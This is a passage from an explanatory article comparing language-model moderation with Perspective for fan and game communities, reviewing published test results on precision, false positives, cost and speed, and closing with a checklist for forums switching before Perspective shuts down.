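2. The model reads the whole prompt and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. The rules and glossary influence that prediction because they are part of the same text.
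3. The prompt asks for a fixed answer, sometimes with a short reason.
4. The program finds the answer and either passes the comment or sends it to a moderator.

The model retains nothing between comments, so the program has to send the rules with each one. Asking for a structured answer helps the program find the answer in the model's output. When Alipour and colleagues tried 11 versions of a prompt on four open models, those that requested JSON, a format designed for software to read, produced the most usable answers.

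When a language model answers with a word such as "safe" instead of a score, moderators lose the threshold they could adjust in Perspective. Some newer models return a probability with each decision. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* tested two of them, Jev and Laya. In several tests, Jev's confidence helped identify which decisions a person should check, but Laya's was less useful.

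### One comment, three prompts

Suppose someone in a television drama forum writes, "Ash got what he deserved. You're next, traitor." The comment and the forum are invented to illustrate the method, and nobody has run these prompts. The moderators could supply the following information:

- **Rules:** Members may insult characters and wish them dead. They may not threaten or insult each other.
- **Glossary:** Ash is a character who dies in episode six. "Traitor" usually means Wren, a character who changes sides, but some members use it for fans of a rival couple.
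- **Thread:** The comment answers a post titled "Say one thing to Wren before the finale".

| The model receives | What it can work out | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| The comment alone | The writer approves of harm to Ash and seems to threaten somebody | Whether Ash and "you" are real people |
| The comment, rules and glossary | Ash is fictional, so the first sentence is allowed | Whether "traitor" means Wren or another member |
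| The comment, rules, glossary and thread | "You" is probably Wren, so the whole comment is allowed | Whether the writer is also mocking a member |

If the same comment were a reply to a member who had just praised the rival couple, it would probably be a threat that broke the rules. A model given a glossary with only "traitor means Wren" might allow it, so entries should include a word's hostile use as well as its friendly one.

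### The test on otome game communities

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* is the closest published test of this approach on a fandom. The researchers collected 620,045 posts from Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo, then labelled a random sample of 4,308 (2,053 from Reddit and 2,255 from Weibo). The sample covered otome communities and, for comparison, general gaming ones.

The prompt used Perspective's definition of toxicity, gave five labelled examples and asked for a reason of fewer than 20 words. It contained no glossary or thread, so the study tests a definition with examples, not the full method illustrated above.

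The researchers set Perspective's thresholds at 0.20 for Reddit and 0.28 for Weibo, the values that gave the best F1 on the labelled posts. The false positive rates below are estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| | Reddit: precision | Recall | False positive rate | Weibo: precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perspective** | 25% | 39% | 5% | 37% | 58% | 12% |
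| **OpenAI's moderation service** | 17% | 6% | 1% | 41% | 12% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 74% | 57% | 1% | 84% | 80% | 2% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 78% | 78% | 1% | 79% | 72% | 2% |
| **GPT-4o** | 90% | 10% | under 1% | 88% | 40% | 1% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** | 4% | 37% | 37% | 9% | 40% | 48% |

On Reddit, GPT-4o mini flagged about 20 harmless posts, compared with about 100 for Perspective, and it caught twice as much abuse. OpenAI's moderation service flagged few harmless posts, but it missed 94% of the toxic ones.

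The choice of model mattered as much as the method. DeepSeek-V3 did best on Chinese posts and GPT-4o mini on English ones. With the same prompt, GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o mini, missed 90% of the toxic Reddit posts. The smallest DeepSeek model flagged more than a third of the harmless ones.

The researchers chose the prompt using the same posts they used for the final scores, which probably raised the language models' scores a little. Perspective had a similar advantage from its tuned thresholds. The Weibo estimates are less certain because the accuracy figures imply that about 11% of the Weibo test posts were toxic, while the paper's codebook gives 18.5%.

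#### What the examples changed

Adding five examples to the prompt raised its recall on Reddit from 49% to 78%, but precision rose only from 76% to 78%. The examples mostly helped the model find more of the abuse, and the share of flagged posts that were harmless barely changed.

The researchers credit part of the improvement to asking the model for a reason. However, a prompt that didn't ask for a reason got the same scores as the chosen prompt without examples, so the tests can't separate the two effects.

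#### The errors left over

GPT-4o mini still wrongly flagged some Reddit posts that used profanity for emphasis or humour, such as "Okay but what the fuck was that ending" (rewritten in the paper). The researchers' own labelling rules cover this case. Under these rules, "this banner is garbage" is harmless because it criticises part of the game, but calling the people who made the banner garbage is toxic.

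The published prompt omits that distinction, and neither of its harmless examples contains swearing. The researchers rewrote the examples for publication, so the originals may have differed. An easy next test would be to add the distinction and a harmless post with a swear word to the prompt.

The model also missed sarcasm and some of the genre's own insults, such as "manwhores". A glossary might help with the insults.

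The model's precision in the main test was 78%, which means that 22% of its flags were counted as errors. But when the researchers read 100 of the posts it had flagged on Reddit, they called only 4% harmless. They put 46% in a middle category, "aggressive disagreement", which included harsh attacks on companies and characters. Many of the errors in the main test were probably posts of this kind.

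The labels also count insults to fictional characters as toxic if they demean the character rather than just criticise the writing. About a third of the toxic Reddit posts targeted characters. If a forum allowed such insults and the model flagged them as often as other abuse, the model's precision would fall from 78% to about 52%. Moderators could change the model's instructions with one sentence, which they can't do with Perspective.

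The researchers relabelled posts from 200 discussions, this time with the conversation visible, and the new human labels agreed closely with the old ones (a kappa of 0.91). Those posts can usually be understood on their own, but replies in a game chat are shorter and depend more on earlier messages.

### Twenty million Twitch messages

*Toxicity in Twitch Chats* applied written definitions on a much larger scale, to 20.2 million messages from 4,452 streams of 14 games. The researchers used Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They first set aside posts from known bots and common harmless messages such as "gg". For each remaining message, they gave Phi-4 Twitch's definitions and the previous ten seconds of chat, and asked whether the message was toxic. Another prompt sorted the toxic messages into categories. Phi-4 labelled 2.4% of all the messages toxic.

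Three game researchers then labelled 50 toxic and 50 harmless messages without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement with Phi-4 was only moderate (average kappa 0.53), but it was about the same as their agreement with each other (0.55).

A kappa of 0.53 is hard to convert into an error rate. If Phi-4's labels determined which 50 of the 100 messages were toxic, each researcher disagreed with the model on about 23 messages. In the worst case, Phi-4 flagged all 23 and the researcher found them harmless, so nearly half the flags would be wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the disagreements were of this kind. Phi-4 also achieved an F1 of 94.5% on a public test set, but those messages were general text with no conversation around them.

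Phi-4 and the researchers often labeled the same message as different types of toxicity. In 30.6% of those disagreements, Phi-4 labeled the message as bullying and a researcher labeled it as profanity. The difference matters in a gaming channel, which may allow swearing at a missed shot but not at the player. The researchers think the disagreements come partly from Twitch's categories, because harassment and profanity are hard to separate in practice.

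Twitch's scheme also counts swearing by itself as a kind of toxicity. Profanity was the main label for 10% of the toxic messages, or about 47,000. In a channel that allows swearing, those flags would be false positives even if Phi-4 had interpreted every word correctly. Moderators of such a channel could prompt the model to identify who a message attacks and to allow the message if it attacks no one.

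### When the rules alone are not enough

Early experiments with Reddit's rules gave mixed results. In LLM-Mod, a 2024 test summarised in *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), Kolla and colleagues gave a language model the rules of nine forums and asked it to find posts that broke them. The model passed 92% of the acceptable posts but caught only 43% of the violations. At these rates, if 5% of a forum's posts broke a rule, about 78% of the model's flags would be wrong.

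*Watch Your Language* (2023) similarly gave the model comments from 95 forums, along with each forum's description and rules. According to *Seeing Like an AI*, GPT-3.5 predicted the moderators' decisions correctly 64% of the time.

Those models are now old, and a forum's public rules are often only a line or two each. More detailed rules helped in a newer test by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images, and tested models including Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and the open model Gemma 4. The models received up to three kinds of instruction:

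- **Labels:** a short description of each kind of harmful content.
- **Rationale:** the principles behind the rules and the kinds of expression they protect.
- **Details:** what each label covers and which exceptions apply.

Models flagged the most posts when given only the labels, far more than the human annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the share they flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. For a fan forum, the exceptions are probably the most useful part. A model given only the rule "no threats" may flag "kill the healer first", which the exception "threats against characters and opponents in a game don't count" would permit.

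The test used a random sample of 1,000 posts to show how the models would do on ordinary traffic. Only 27 of the posts were unsafe, so small differences in recall mean little. With the full instructions, Gemini 3.5 had 55% precision and 67% recall, while GPT-5.6 had 31% precision and 58% recall. These figures imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 15 of the 973 harmless posts (1.5%) and GPT-5.6 about 35 (3.6%).

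Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts in that sample but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. Majumdar and colleagues judged each post without its thread, and many of Bluesky's labels concern sexual or graphic images, so the study is better evidence about detailed instructions than about fan banter.

### Adding past decisions as examples

Labelled examples can show a model a forum's habits where the rules are vague, but they can also make it flag too much. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen tried two ways of adding examples in their test on Dota 2 chat. One prompt always contained the same five randomly chosen messages, three of them toxic. The other contained the five labelled messages most similar to the one under review. The table shows how many of the 68 harmless messages each model wrongly flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall.

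| | No examples | Five fixed examples | Five similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 16 | 31 | 32 |
| **GPT-4** | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The similar examples helped both models catch more abuse but also led to more wrong flags. With the fixed examples, GPT-4 caught less abuse than before.

Majumdar and colleagues also found that similar examples led to more flags, especially for rudeness. Typical examples of each kind of harm worked better, and with them Gemini 3.5 did about as well as with the full written instructions. Each prompt contained roughly nine harmful examples for every safe one, which may have made the models more likely to flag text.

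In contrast, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* found that similar past decisions generally helped Jev. One of its test sets pairs a Reddit comment that broke a forum's rule with an acceptable comment from the same discussion. The list of rules was the same with and without the past decisions, and adding the decisions helped Jev choose the right rule. The decisions often changed how many comments Laya flagged without making it better at telling good comments from bad.

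A sensible first prompt for a fan forum would include a few harmless comments that the old classifier flagged, each paired with a hostile comment that uses the same word. The pairs in the forum's test set can serve as templates, but the exact test pairs should stay out of the prompt, because the test would then mostly measure whether the model can copy.

### Models built to apply a written policy

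gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model that OpenAI trained to label text under any policy a developer supplies. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how it can work in practice. The policy goes into the model's standing instructions, the model reasons about the text, and its reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A moderator can read the reasoning, though it sometimes contains rules that aren't in the policy.

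OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies at once. The larger safeguard model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5, a general model, 43.2%. An answer counted only if it was right for every policy, so the larger model could do much better on a forum's single rule.

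OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this kind of model where the subject is nuanced, labelled samples are scarce, and good explanations matter more than speed. Many fan forums meet these conditions. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can perform better. None of these results come from game or fan communities.

Other safety models adapt less well to a new policy, and can flag more harmless posts than the general models they were built from. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 on 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations. It flagged 15.3% of them under its built-in rules and 4.5% when given Bluesky's. Llama 4, the general model behind it, flagged 2.0% with the same instructions. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept different policies, flagged 7.3%, compared with 1.6% for the general model it came from.

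### Speed and cost

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen compared language models with smaller classifiers on accuracy, speed and cost. One small classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments and used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Another, a small transformer called DistilBERT, was trained on Dota 2 chat. The false positive rates below are again estimates.

| | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Time per message | Cost per million messages |
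|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Embeddings with a simple classifier** | 94% | 61% | 3% | 0.04 seconds | $0.50 |
| **Fine-tuned DistilBERT** | 95% | 92% | 4% | 0.1 seconds | $5 |
| **GPT-3.5, no examples** | 63% | 84% | 24% | 0.7 seconds | $1,400 |
| **GPT-4, no examples** | 83% | 91% | 9% | 1.1 seconds | about $1,400 |

DistilBERT looks best on every measure that matters to a busy game, but it had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of chat. Its recall also fell to 67% on a second sample. The small classifiers were tested on 654 messages and the language models on only 100, a smaller share of which were toxic, so the precision figures are not directly comparable.

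The cost figures are also rough. They are slightly lower for GPT-3.5 with five examples than with none, although the provider charges by the amount of text, so adding examples should raise the cost. Prices and models have changed since, but large models will probably still cost more because they do far more computation per message.

At those prices, a forum would pay about 5 cents a week to classify 10,000 comments with DistilBERT, or $14 with GPT-4. Newer models with longer instructions can cost more. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run 4,000 posts through Gemini 3.5, or about 1.2 cents each. At that rate, the same forum would pay about $120 a week, though plain text should cost less than posts with images.

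A forum can also run an open model on its own hardware. In the Bluesky test, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full instructions, so 10,000 posts would take about three and a half hours. Adding examples slowed it to about 10 a minute. The Twitch researchers needed 306 hours on four graphics cards, or about 16 messages a second, which is fast enough for many individual channels but not for all of Twitch.

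Delay matters more in live chat than on a forum. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen put the limit for real-time game chat at about a tenth of a second. A model that takes a second must either hold up every message or delete abuse after people have seen it.

Letting a fast classifier choose which comments the language model reads saves time and money. OpenAI does this with its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard. In the invented game forum, the language model would check only the 650 comments that the old classifier flags each week, for about $8 even at Gemini's price. It could clear many of the 490 harmless ones before a moderator sees them. But it would never check the 40 abusive comments that the old classifier missed, and it might wrongly clear some of the 160 that the classifier caught.

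### Keeping the instructions accurate

A glossary goes out of date as soon as a new character, patch or joke arrives. The otome researchers propose a weekly routine: a program collects frequent new words, a language model predicts whether each is toxic in context, and a person reviews the list. They haven't tested this routine, which they designed to catch abuse that uses disguised or unfamiliar words. To reduce false positives, moderators would also need to add friendly uses to the glossary, and the best place to find them is among the past week's wrong flags.

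Some of a community's expectations aren't in its written rules. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) describes research in which the comments Reddit moderators approved shared many traits with the ones they removed, including insults. A model given only the rule against insults can't distinguish the insults moderators accept from the ones they remove. Moderators can write down the exceptions they notice and give the model past decisions as examples of the rest.

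Longer instructions are not always better. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, it never cited half of the 177 rules. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post, and a model can follow a rule without citing it. Still, moderators should try removing instructions as well as adding them, and keep those that improve decisions.

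Two models can also apply the same rules differently. In the Bluesky test, Gemma 4 often labeled a post rude when another open model, Qwen 3.5, labeled it safe. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers reviewed these posts and agreed on which label was better only 40% of the time. More precise rules might reduce these disagreements, but moderators have some of the same ones with each other.

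Even a single model can be inconsistent, as Claude Haiku 5.5 was when Yue ran it again. The otome researchers used a setting that adds some randomness to each answer, while Majumdar and colleagues turned that randomness off. Alipour and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to prompt wording.

Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt can never fully control a model's decisions, however good the model is. A new rule may therefore have no effect, or may affect comments it was not meant for. Moderators should rerun their labelled sample after every change to the rules, the glossary or the model.

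### Replacing Perspective

Discourse, which makes widely used forum software, offers a Perspective plugin that warns people before they post and flags comments for moderators. According to its documentation, friendly swearing can trigger the standard toxicity score. In the example given, a man swears while telling another man that he loves him. The plugin flags that post at its default settings, but not if the forum switches to the "severe toxicity" score.

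As Perspective closes, replies on Discourse's support forum recommend Discourse's AI features instead. Customers already use one called "Triage by Persona", and one reply says it does everything the Perspective plugin does while allowing for each community's needs. After somebody pointed out that Perspective was ending, another reply suggested combining the AI plugin with Discourse's automation tools. Neither reply gives error rates.

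One forum owner complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 had not been good enough for their community and was advised to try a newer version. That may well help, but the otome results show that a more capable model can do worse with the same prompt.

A forum that still uses Perspective can prepare for the change before 31 December 2026:

1. Save Perspective's scores for a recent sample of comments and have members label them.
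2. Run the same comments through two or three language models with the forum's rules and a short glossary.
3. Compare false positive rate and recall, and read the wrong flags to see which rule or glossary entry is missing.
4. Test the corrected prompt on comments that played no part in writing it.
5. For the first few weeks, send the chosen model's flags to a moderator and don't remove anything automatically.

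If the forum misses the deadline, it can still compare the new model with its moderators' labels, but not with Perspective, whose scores will no longer be available.
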